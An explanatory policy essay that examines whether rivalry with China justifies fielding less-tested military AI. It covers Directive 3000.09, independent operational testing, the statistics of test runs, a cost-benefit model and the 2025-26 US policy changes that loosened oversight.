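# Does competition with China justify fielding less-tested military AI?

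## Military testing and what "less tested" means for AI

The United States and China are both building artificial intelligence into their armed forces, including in drones that recognise targets, software that helps staff officers decide what to strike, and chatbots that draft memos. Americans disagree about how much testing such systems need before fielding, which means giving them to military units for real use. Some officials and commentators expect China to field military AI sooner and with lighter testing, and conclude that the United States must accept less testing to keep pace. Some critics answer that rivalry makes testing more valuable, because an enemy will look for flaws the testers missed. Others answer that if rivals both cut testing, they endanger each other, regardless of who is ahead.

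In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, while competitors deployed theirs "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Later that month the Government Accountability Office, or GAO (2026), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that staff cuts had weakened the Pentagon's independent testing office. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the auditors warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The President's memorandum also orders "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national security agencies, so the dispute is over how much testing to do, what kind, who should do it and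 when, rather than whether to test at all.

### How a drone gets from the workshop to a unit

Test and evaluation (T&E) is how a military uses trials and analysis to learn what a system can do and where it fails, and to decide whether to field it. For example, a small attack drone might carry a camera and a neural network, a program that has learned from many labelled pictures to tell tanks from everything else. A soldier launches the drone towards a patch of ground, where it searches for tanks and dives on the first one it finds.

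The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, made an armed drone's path to fielding depend on whether the soldier chose a specific target. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If the soldier picked out one tank on a screen and the drone only homed in on it, the drone was semi-autonomous. If the soldier sent it to find any tank in the area, it was autonomous, because the directive did not count choosing a class or model of vehicle as selecting a target. An unarmed version that only reported tanks fell outside the directive.

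The autonomous version needed its first approval before formal development. That approval had to come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. They had to verify that the design would let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the drone would break off or ask its operator if it could not finish the attack within the intended time and area, that a test plan existed, and that lawyers had done a preliminary review.

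Developmental testing comes next. The builder and the programme office (the officials who manage the purchase) do most of it, to check whether the drone meets its specification. They might run the network on thousands of pictures held back from training, then fly the drone in a simulator, then over parked vehicles on a range. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees this stage.

Operational testing checks whether ordinary soldiers can make the drone work in the kind of fighting the army wants it for. The statute, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 139*, defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". So infantry with normal training launch the drone in wind and smoke, while an opposing unit drapes nets over its tanks, sets out decoys and jams the radio link. A drone can pass developmental testing and still fail operational testing. For example, the specification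 might have required it to recognise 95% of tanks in plain view, but tank crews in a war try to stay hidden.

Lawyers then complete their review. The military department buying the drone must ensure, in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel, that the drone is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. This step depends on the earlier ones, since a lawyer can hardly judge whether a weapon can distinguish tanks from ambulances without knowing how often it confuses them.

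The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the vice chairman decided whether to field the drone. They had to verify that it had been tested in realistic conditions, including against enemy action, and that engineers could reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour found later. The semi-autonomous version was exempt from both senior reviews and went through the ordinary purchasing process. So did certain supervised defences, such as a system that shoots down missile salvos aimed at a crewed ship. All of them still had to undergo developmental and operational testing.

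Even the 2023 text did not require certainty. It defined minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, which "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Paul Scharre, who annotated the directive for the think tank CNAS (2023), pointed out that under the older version testers had to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, while under the new one they needed "sufficient confidence", which he called a softer requirement.

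### Rules in law and rules the Pentagon can waive

The independent office that GAO worried about is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983. DOT&E says it picks programmes for an oversight list, approves their operational test plans, decides whether the threats and targets in a test are realistic enough, watches the tests, analyses the data separately and reports to both the Secretary and Congress. It does not normally run the trials itself, and in developmental testing it may only advise, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. The office is valuable because it answers to the Secretary and Congress, so the Director has much less reason to want a drone to pass than a programme office that has spent years on it. The President must also explain to Congress any decision to remove a Director.

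Several of these protections are law, so only Congress can lift them. According to PolicyRisk's digest of the relevant section, contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and computer simulation alone does not count as operational testing. Congress has also long barred major weapon programmes from going beyond low-rate production before they complete initial operational testing, according to CounselStack's history of the rule.

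Directive 3000.09, by contrast, is Pentagon policy rather than statute, so officials can waive or rewrite it. The 2023 text let the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the two senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". A waiver left the separate duty to test in place, but three senior officials no longer had to confirm that the testing had happened. Congress appears to have made notification a condition of such waivers, judging by the title of a provision, "Notification of waivers", in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws. In June 2026, a Senate committee endorsed a draft that would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The President's memorandum that month ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within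 90 days.

The difference matters for the drone because the bar on early mass production applies to major programmes, and a cheap drone may never be one. The Pentagon may also buy it through a fast route called the "middle tier of acquisition", which lies outside DOT&E's formal mandate, as GAO's auditors noted in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The directive required realistic testing of every autonomous weapon, regardless of how the Pentagon bought it or whether DOT&E oversaw it, so it covered small AI weapons that the other rules might miss. But officials can change the directive on their own.

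### Why AI is hard to test

Testers of a bomb fuse can try the extremes of heat, cold and shock and trust that the fuse will behave sensibly in between. Testers of a neural network can't assume this, and they can't try every input either. A black-and-white camera frame of 640 by 480 pixels in 256 shades of grey can take $256^{307{,}200}$ forms, a number about 740,000 digits long. Nearly all of these are noise, but the pictures that matter (tanks at every angle and distance, in every light, partly hidden by every kind of hedge) are still far too many to list. The Pentagon's developmental-testing office says on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

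Performance can also drop when conditions differ from those in training. The network learns whatever separates tanks from other things in its training pictures. If most of those tanks stood on dry ground in summer, it may have learned to rely on dust and shadow in a way that fails in snow, and it may assign as much confidence to its wrong answers as to its right ones. A high score on pictures held back for testing is weak evidence that the network will work in other conditions if those pictures came from the same summer.

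Retraining the network to cope with snow also changes its behaviour in other conditions, possibly including sand, where it used to work. The directive therefore required new tests after changes, to confirm that critical safety features had not degraded, and a new senior review when the algorithms, targets or surroundings differed substantially from what officials had approved. It also required testers to confirm that engineers could reprogram the algorithms rapidly on new data. Both requirements are reasonable, but they are in tension because each quick update makes the older test results a little less informative.

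Unlike snow, an opposing army will study the drone and change its own paint, decoys and jamming once it learns what fools the camera. Some countermeasures go as far as adversarial attacks, which deliberately manipulate a system's inputs, training data or software to cause errors.

These points apply across countries. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts worked for nearly two years on CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). They listed opacity, frequent updates, dependence on data and exposure to attack among the features that set AI apart, and concluded that testing has to continue throughout a system's life. The Department of Defense has also written separate AI guidance for developmental testing, in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and for operational testing, in *DoD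 Manual 5000.101* (2024).

### What a clean test record proves

A little arithmetic shows how much testing it takes to establish even a modest claim. Suppose that the drone fails on a fraction $p$ of its flights, and that the flights are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through $n$ flights without a single failure is $(1-p)^n$. To say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%, testers need a clean run so long that a drone with a 1% failure rate would manage it at most 5% of the time:

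$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

That is 299 flights with no failures, or 473 if one fails. To show a failure rate under one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 flights with no failures.

After a shorter run of 30 clean flights, testers can say with the same confidence only that the drone fails on less than about 9.5% of flights. A drone that fails once in every 20 flights on average has roughly a one-in-five chance of completing all 30 without a failure.

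The assumptions are also generous. Three hundred flights in one afternoon over the same six tanks amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials, because most of them repeat what the first few showed. The result also applies only to the mix of conditions tested, so 300 flights without a failure in summer don't establish the failure rate in winter. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again each time the system is retrained.

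People who want to move faster can fairly use the same calculation. If every software update had to wait for 300 flights in every climate, the drone would rarely be updated, and outdated drones fail too. In practice, testers rely on other evidence, such as records from earlier versions and simulations checked against real flights. All real testing stops short of proof, and people disagree about how far short is acceptable.

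### Four ways to test less

"Less testing" can mean fewer trials, such as 30 flights instead of the planned 300. This is the most transparent way to cut testing, because anyone can calculate the effect. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 9.5%, which a commander in a desperate war might sensibly accept.

"Less tested" can also mean tested in less realistic conditions. The testers still fly 300 times, but over uncovered tanks in good weather with nobody jamming. The statistics look as good as before, and readers can't tell from them that the trials left out the conditions of a real war. For AI this is probably the more dangerous way to reduce testing, because a network can perform very badly outside familiar conditions.

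Trials can also be less independent when the builder runs and judges them. A builder that picks the test cases also decides whether a drone that circled a decoy for a minute before finding the tank has failed. Small lenient judgments like this add up, and an outsider who sees only the final score cannot correct for them.

Finally, a military can move trials to after fielding, so that troops receive the drone early and engineers learn from its use. Combat supplies more realistic data than any range. The experts in the CNAS dialogue also wanted testing to continue after deployment, but in addition to testing beforehand. Earlier testing matters because a failure that would only destroy a drone on the range may kill the wrong people once troops are using it. Testing after fielding helps only if somebody records the failures and can withdraw the system.

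A faster schedule need not involve any of the four. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) urged the Pentagon to have developmental and operational testers plan together, in repeated rounds and with detailed digital models, so that a first usable version could reach troops sooner. GAO reported that the Pentagon agreed. Cutting duplicated tests and idle months between stages loses no knowledge about the weapon.

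### Chatbots, targeting software and weapons

How much any of these cuts matters depends on what the AI does. If an office chatbot botches the summary of a maintenance log, someone loses an hour. The Pentagon's rules have long been lighter for office software. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), the manager of a business system develops its test strategy. The President's memorandum calls for putting the most advanced commercial models in the hands of national security staff "without delay". Much of what it covers is presumably office work, for which light testing with quick corrections may well be the right approach. Mistakes matter far more in an autonomous drone, where they lead to a strike before anyone can catch them.

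Decision support for targeting lies between them, and the rules fit it worst. Such software might scan satellite pictures and rank possible targets for an officer, who makes the choice. Because a person decides, the software may not count as a weapon, and Directive 3000.09 did not apply to systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, argues that this distinction no longer holds and that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI cover more than the directive does, but GAO found in October 2026 that projects do not always follow them closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). GAO's survey included target-recognition work.

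How much the software's testing matters depends on how long the officer has to review each target. An officer with an hour can check the software's suggestion against other intelligence and catch a good share of its errors. If there are only twenty seconds, the officer is mostly approving whatever the software ranked first, so testing the software matters nearly as much as testing the drone.

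## The case for accepting less testing to keep pace with China

The argument for fielding AI sooner starts from the fact that when an officer has only twenty seconds to review a target, it is usually because the enemy is moving fast. Suppose a swarm of self-steering Chinese drones attacks an American ship. The crew can't track and shoot them all by hand, and an AI defence that is still a year of trials away from being fielded can't help. A partly tested version that stops most of the drones, but occasionally mistakenly fires at a bird, could save the ship.

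The best-known version of this argument comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel of business leaders and former officials that Congress set up. Its 2021 *Final Report* called defending against AI-capable adversaries without AI "an invitation to disaster", because people could not keep up with drone swarms or missile attacks unaided. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, went further in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

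Harvard students made the case in a debate on the administration's AI policy, which a rapporteur summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*. The team assigned to defend the policy argued that the most dangerous risk is technological inferiority, so "an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow".

Incentives inside the Pentagon strengthen the argument, because they tend to push even competent, well-meaning officials to test too much. A testing office has to answer for the failures of a weapon it approved, but hardly anyone is held responsible when troops suffer losses because a useful weapon arrived late.

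### How the argument developed

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that the American military could lose its technical edge in the same period if it did not adopt AI faster. *AI and Warfare*, a chapter of the same report, urged senior officials to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies". The government technology news site FedScoop summed up the commission's message as a choice between fielding AI quickly and risking defeat in the next big war.

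They did not ask for less testing, however. In NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, they called for an "entirely new type" of testing for AI and more research money to develop it. They reasoned that if AI systems routinely fail, leaders won't adopt them and operators won't use them. They accepted that some risk would remain, and wanted the people in charge to ask how much confidence in a machine was enough in the circumstances.

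The commissioners also made the claim about China's standards. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* found "little evidence" that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures, and described the Russian and Chinese processes as "secret, if they exist at all". Schmidt told reporters that he trusted the American military's procedures but was "not comfortable that all the other countries have the same rules", according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021).

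This argument is weaker than it sounds. A country can keep its procedures secret and still test thoroughly. The commissioners accused Russia, not China, of deploying "risky and under-tested weapon systems"; Russia had sent poorly performing robot vehicles to Syria. As evidence about China, they cited its pursuit of autonomy in many systems and its exports of armed drones, including one that its manufacturer advertised as capable of autonomous strikes. They also listed the pressure to field "new and untested systems" among the dangers of AI competition.

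Seven months later Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Air Force's first chief software officer in protest at the slow pace of change, made a much bolder claim. He told the *Financial Times* that the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years and that "it's already a done deal", according to Insurance Journal's *Pentagon Ex-Software Chief Claims China Has Already Won AI Battle* (2021). He partly blamed ethical debates about AI and Google's reluctance to work for the Pentagon, according to TWZ's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race*. In his resignation letter he had complained mostly about other things, such as officers with no computing experience running cloud services for millions of users.

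Chaillan backed away from the claim within the week, after Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, said it was "absolutely not true" that China led in military AI. Chaillan wrote, "I never said we lost the AI war", and explained that he had meant the United States would lose if it did not wake up. Verdict also found him listed as founder of a cybersecurity company that sells to federal agencies. That commercial interest is a reason to check his claims, but his own retreat is a better reason not to rely on the original one.

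Pentagon leaders at the time wanted to compete without taking more risk. Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, said in July 2021 that the United States was "not going to cut corners on safety, security, or ethics" in AI. The tone had hardened somewhat by 2023. When some people called for a six-month pause in AI work, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, answered "No" (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). Later that year the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap drones quickly. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected it to bring forward decisions about weapons that choose their own targets.

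The commission had advised accepting more risk, and Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 made it a rule that moving too slowly was the worse risk. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he reasoned that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that the side that learned and updated faster would win. He concluded that officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war". Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, observed that the strategy assumes there is an arms race without arguing that there is one.

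Hegseth did not mention China by name, and he wrote that the United States already led its adversaries in military AI. Chaillan wanted haste because he thought America was behind, while Hegseth wanted it to keep America's lead. If both arguments lead to the same advice, that advice must rest on a belief that speed matters more than reliability, whoever is ahead.

In NSPM-11, his memorandum of June 2026, President Trump argued for speed by contrasting American bureaucracy with the lax oversight of competitors, whom he again did not name. But he also required that AI be reliable and controllable, and promised "rigorous oversight". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift "from cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". By contrast, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the former official Nguyen read the memorandum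 as treating speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Horowitz, also a former official, found more continuity than change, though he doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry it out.

### Five claims the argument needs

A person can accept some parts of this argument and reject others, so it helps to take them separately.

**China fields military AI sooner.** Radha Plumb, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, and Michael Horowitz are the most careful advocates of faster adoption outside government. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025), they wrote that Chinese adoption was accelerating with the help of subsidies, stolen intellectual property and American technology, including advanced chips that Washington had recently allowed China to buy. The argument for less testing works only if China leads in systems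 that its units actually use, and in the same kind of system that the United States proposes to field faster. A Chinese lead in drone swarms, for example, would be a poor reason to rush an American logistics chatbot.

The claim that **China is faster partly because it tests less** has the least support in its defenders' own documents. The commission inferred it from a lack of information, and the President's complaint was about human oversight, not testing. A weapon can pass thousands of trials and still operate without human supervision. The President gave no evidence for his complaint, and in the same memorandum he told the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI governance.

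The claim matters because it links a Chinese lead to a particular American remedy, less testing. If China is faster because it has more drone factories or simpler purchasing rules, cutting American tests would copy the wrong thing. Plumb and Horowitz mostly blamed the Pentagon's "slow administrative and budget process" for its delays. The Atlantic Council's *Eye to eye in AI* likewise listed bureaucracy and an outdated contracting system, although it also named a "risk-averse organizational culture", which might well include excessive testing.

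**Being late is worse than being unreliable.** Hegseth stated this as a general rule, but it can't be true of every system. It is plausible for the ship under attack, whose crew will probably die without a defence. It is also plausible for an office chatbot, because its mistakes do little harm and a few months of extra testing would prevent little. It is much less plausible for an autonomous weapon on peacetime patrol, where a failure could kill people and there is no attack to stop.

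The commission gave a reason why delay might do more harm than it seems to. Its members wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves" and confer large first-mover advantages. If so, a year's delay now could mean a bigger gap later, and the harm from being late would extend to every battle in which the gap mattered. But their remark about operators refusing to use unreliable AI counts against accepting less testing, because fielding a system early doesn't help if troops switch it off.

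**Developers learn things from field use that they cannot learn from tests.** Hegseth wanted to measure success through "continuous field experimentation", with feedback in days and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". This is probably the most persuasive part of the case, since soldiers do things with equipment that no test planner has thought of. Plumb and Horowitz cited the Pentagon's project to link sensors and commanders across the armed services. Its developers worked directly with military users, produced a minimum usable version in eighteen months and deployed it around the world six months later.

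However, that example supports early contact with users more than it supports less testing. Plumb and Horowitz called the tools "validated", and the software gave information to people who could check it. What a unit can learn also depends on what it encounters. In peacetime, an American air defence system would face friendly aircraft and practice targets, so engineers could learn a lot about false alarms but little about Chinese swarms. Hegseth asked for figures on deployment speed and usage as well as mission impact, but the first two can look excellent even when the software is wrong.

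**There is no other way to make up the time.** Defenders argue least for this premise, perhaps because their own complaints undercut it. Hegseth listed data sharing, security permits, contracting and hiring among the things that slow AI down. Fixing any of these could save months without reducing what the military learns about the weapon, and so could planning developmental and operational tests together, as GAO recommended. A defender could reply that reforming contracts and hiring takes years, while an official can waive a test tomorrow. That is a fair point in an emergency, but a weaker one five years after the commission asked for the same reforms.

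### Testing faster and treating testing as an obstacle

People who agree that the Pentagon should speed up can want different things. In the modest version, officials test faster, drop trials that add little and knowingly accept some remaining risk, as a wartime commander does by settling for 30 clean flights instead of 300. The commissioners held a similar view, as do Plumb and Horowitz, who want the Pentagon to "push the go button" but call the choice between speed and responsible use a "false dichotomy".

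In the strong version of the argument, testing is itself one of the things holding the military back. Hegseth's wording suggests this view, though it is ambiguous. He ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate blockers to data sharing", security permits, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The words "other policies that inhibit" suggest that testing is one of the inhibiting policies, though the order could also mean removing whatever delays the testers. The strategy also created a board with power to waive non-statutory requirements. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that in a speech that month Hegseth again listed test and evaluation among the barriers and said "we are blowing up these barriers".

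Bluntness has some merit in an organisation of about three million people, where every office can explain why its own check is indispensable and a polite request for balance may change nothing. But the modest version of the case depends on testing. A commander can accept a known risk only if somebody has measured it, and an official who waives the trial gives up the measurement needed to judge whether the waiver was wise.

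More recent statements have mixed the dispute over testing with one over whether to slow AI development in general. In September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer told people who wanted such a slowdown that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Earlier that month another senior official had pushed back against an AI company researcher's public warning (Claims Journal, 2026, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*). Someone who wants 300 test flights before a drone goes to a unit is not proposing to disarm, and may want the drone as much as those who would field it sooner.

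### When fielding early pays

One can write the trade-off down for a single system. Let $m$ be the number of months that lighter testing saves, $p$ the chance that war begins in any given month, and $V$ the value of having the system if it does. Let $q$ be the added chance of a serious failure and $C$ the cost of that failure. Early fielding pays if

$$m \times p \times V > q \times C$$

The following numbers are invented, and the units of value are arbitrary as long as $V$ and $C$ share them. Suppose that lighter testing saves 12 months, the monthly chance of war is 0.5%, the system would be worth 100 units in a war, and skipping the tests adds a 10% chance of a failure that costs 50 units. Then

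$$12 \times 0.005 \times 100 = 6 \qquad \text{against} \qquad 0.10 \times 50 = 5$$

and early fielding wins narrowly. If the monthly chance of war is 0.2%, the gain falls to 2.4 while the expected cost stays at 5, so the military should finish the tests. The two sides balance at a monthly chance of about 0.42%, or roughly 5% a year. Nobody can estimate the chance of a war with China that precisely, so two people could agree about everything to do with the weapon and still disagree about whether to rush it.

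Under the modest version, the gain can exceed the loss even when war is unlikely. Suppose officials drop a redundant trial, which saves three months and adds only a 1% chance of failure. At a 0.2% monthly chance of war, the gain is 0.6 and the loss is 0.5. If the trial was not redundant after all, and dropping it adds a 10% chance of failure, the gain is still 0.6 but the loss is 5. The result therefore depends mostly on correctly identifying which trials are redundant, and a general instruction to move faster doesn't help officials do that.

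Learning in the field adds to the left-hand side. If a year of early use made the system 10 units more valuable in any war during the following five years, it would add $60 \times 0.005 \times 10 = 3$ units in the first case, raising the gain to 9, against 5 on the right-hand side. With the lower chance of war, it would add 1.2, raising the gain to only 3.6. But $V$ must be the value of the system as it would perform after lighter testing. If undiscovered faults cut that value from 100 units to 80, the original gain of 6 would fall to 4.8, and early fielding would no longer be worthwhile.

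The sum also assumes that the serious failure can happen in peacetime, as when an air defence battery shoots down an airliner. If the system could only fail in a war, the expected loss of 5 would apply only if war came, and the net gain would be $12 \times 0.005 \times (100 - 5) = 5.7$. Early fielding would then be worthwhile at any chance of war above zero. That favours sending half-tested weapons to units and keeping them in storage until war starts. But nobody learns from a weapon in storage, so a defender of speed can't fully claim both this advantage and the benefits of learning in the field.

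China's testing standards affect the sum only by changing when Chinese systems arrive and how well they work, and so how much an American system would be worth in a war. If China fields a swarm early and it works, the American ship needs its defence just as badly whether Chinese engineers tested the drones for a month or for three years. If they skipped the tests and half the drones fail, the ship needs it somewhat less. Evidence that China tests lightly is therefore not by itself a reason for the United States to do the same, and it could even be a reason to hurry less.

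## US testing rules loosened in 2025 and 2026

Between May 2025 and June 2026, the Pentagon and the White House made much of this argument policy. They cut the staff who check other people's tests, made it easier to waive the Pentagon's own rules, and set a short deadline for giving troops newly released AI models. They left the main laws on operational testing unchanged. They also ordered some new testing, although much of it depends on funding and follow-up documents.

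### Fewer people to check the tests

In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth cut DOT&E to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He wrote that an internal review had found that some of the office's work was redundant or not required by law. The office's main legal duties did not shrink, so it must cover fewer programmes or spend less time on each.

This cut made testing less independent. The armed services run the trials themselves, so it did not by itself cancel any test flights, but fewer outsiders are there to notice that a trial left out jamming or that a programme office counted a doubtful run as a success. Such faults may never enter the record, as the GAO auditors warned.

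DOT&E may face a second cut. President Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported. He sent the request to Congress on April 3, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Congress decides whether to accept the cut and has been slow to act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft in mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

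The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which oversees how the military applies its principles for responsible AI, is also understaffed. It is part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the military's adoption of AI. In an audit published in October 2026, GAO found that the division had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts as of February. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April.

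A council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that the division had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The gap began before Trump returned to office, so the new policy can't fully explain it.

### Waivers and the 30-day rule

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. For the attack drone, the board could not let the contractor's employees run the operational tests, or let a major programme go into full production early, because the law forbids both. But it could waive test rules that exist only in Pentagon manuals, and on its face it could waive much of Directive 3000.09, including the duty to test an autonomous weapon in realistic conditions. The directive limits the Deputy Secretary's waivers to cases of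 urgent military need, but Hegseth did not place that limit on the board.

In the Department of War's strategy, Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up the board. The same official oversees developmental testing and receives monthly reports on how quickly the leading AI projects are moving. One person therefore has to protect the tests, remove obstacles to speed and watch the schedule. Hegseth did not require the board to publish its waivers, so it is hard for outsiders to know how often, if ever, the board has dropped a test.

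He also told the CDAO to make arrangements with AI companies so that the Pentagon can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion". He gave the same status to "model objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning, but not to reliability or any other criterion.

The 30-day rule covers general-purpose commercial models, the kind that run chatbots, not the network in a drone's camera. But one of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is meant to build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) for battle management and decision support. Its work ranges from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The same model could therefore be used to draft memos in one office and rank targets in another, and Hegseth set the same deadline for both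 uses.

Thirty days is enough for some kinds of testing. A computer can put 3,000 questions to a new model in an afternoon and mark the ones with known answers. Trials with people take longer. Suppose a company releases a new model every two months, and testers need four months to plan, run and analyse an exercise in which staff officers use it under pressure. Every report would then describe a model the officers had already stopped using. Testers would probably rely on automatic question sets instead, which can't show whether a tired officer would notice a wrong answer.

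Hegseth wrote that the newest models are "smarter and more robust every day". If he is right, a long delay leaves troops with a model that is worse overall. But a newer model can still be worse at one task, just as the drone's network can lose some of its skill over sand when it learns to cope with snow. A unit that uses a model to rank targets needs to test each new version on that task before adopting it.

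The funding rules also favour speed. Hegseth told the CDAO to rank AI projects by speed and impact, and said later funding would depend mainly on how much people used a system and how it affected the mission. The strategy does include some testing. In the Swarm Forge project, elite units and technology developers are to try out new ways of fighting with AI, and Ender's Foundry is meant to improve simulations. A third project, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", which seems to leave too little time for an operational test.

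Hegseth kept looking for faster ways to buy and field weapons in the autumn. In September 2026 he announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Its planners want to discuss new purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress doesn't act, they wrote, Hegseth can delegate existing powers (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). His guidance on counter-drone weapons, reported in November, aims to shorten approvals for buying and fielding them (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Neither step is by itself a cut in testing, because approvals can be shortened without shortening tests.

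### What NSPM-11 ordered

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 is harder to classify because he ordered both more speed and more testing. He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. He also withdrew President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on national security AI, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

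The guidance attached to Biden's memorandum was withdrawn with it. That guidance covered more than weapons. It told agencies to test high-impact AI in a realistic setting before using it, though officials could grant waivers. Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days and wanted it to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2025, also require testing before agencies use high-impact AI. If the replacement follows them closely, withdrawing the old guidance may change little.

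In the same memorandum, Trump gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. They also had to write a strategy for managing AI risk that included minimum security practices. Standard methods would be useful because a commander can't compare a 1% failure rate in one programme with a 3% rate in another if the two count failures differently. But Trump did not say what score a system must reach before troops receive it.

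He also asked for a plan for computing facilities that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. On a range, testers could try systems against decoys, jamming and bad weather, which a laboratory lacks.

In the memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be robust, which he defined as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, even "outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, that requires a great deal of testing, because testers would have to try conditions the designers never planned for. The deadlines passed on September 3 and October 3, and it is unclear how many of the required documents the agencies have finished.

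### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

A new version of Directive 3000.09 was among the documents due on September 3. As of early December it was unclear whether the Pentagon had issued it, so its effect on testing is unknown. Trump instructed that the update ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, fit the rest of his memorandum, and be reviewed every year. These instructions are general enough that the Pentagon could follow them and either leave the wording of the testing requirement unchanged or make the requirement much easier to waive.

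Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, worried that the rewrite would weaken the safeguards. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough for adequate analysis and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it compressed testing. He also raised the risk that an ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces if an American autonomous weapon killed its soldiers or civilians, which the simple calculation for one weapon leaves out.

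Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less concerned. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. He has a point, since commanders suffer when their weapons fail, but the monthly reports on deployment speed give the officials who run AI projects an incentive to deploy quickly.

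A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require that, since it allows autonomous weapons that pass the reviews and tests. The military relies on testing to prevent errors in these weapons that an operator might catch, so a promise about human operators cannot replace a commitment to test.

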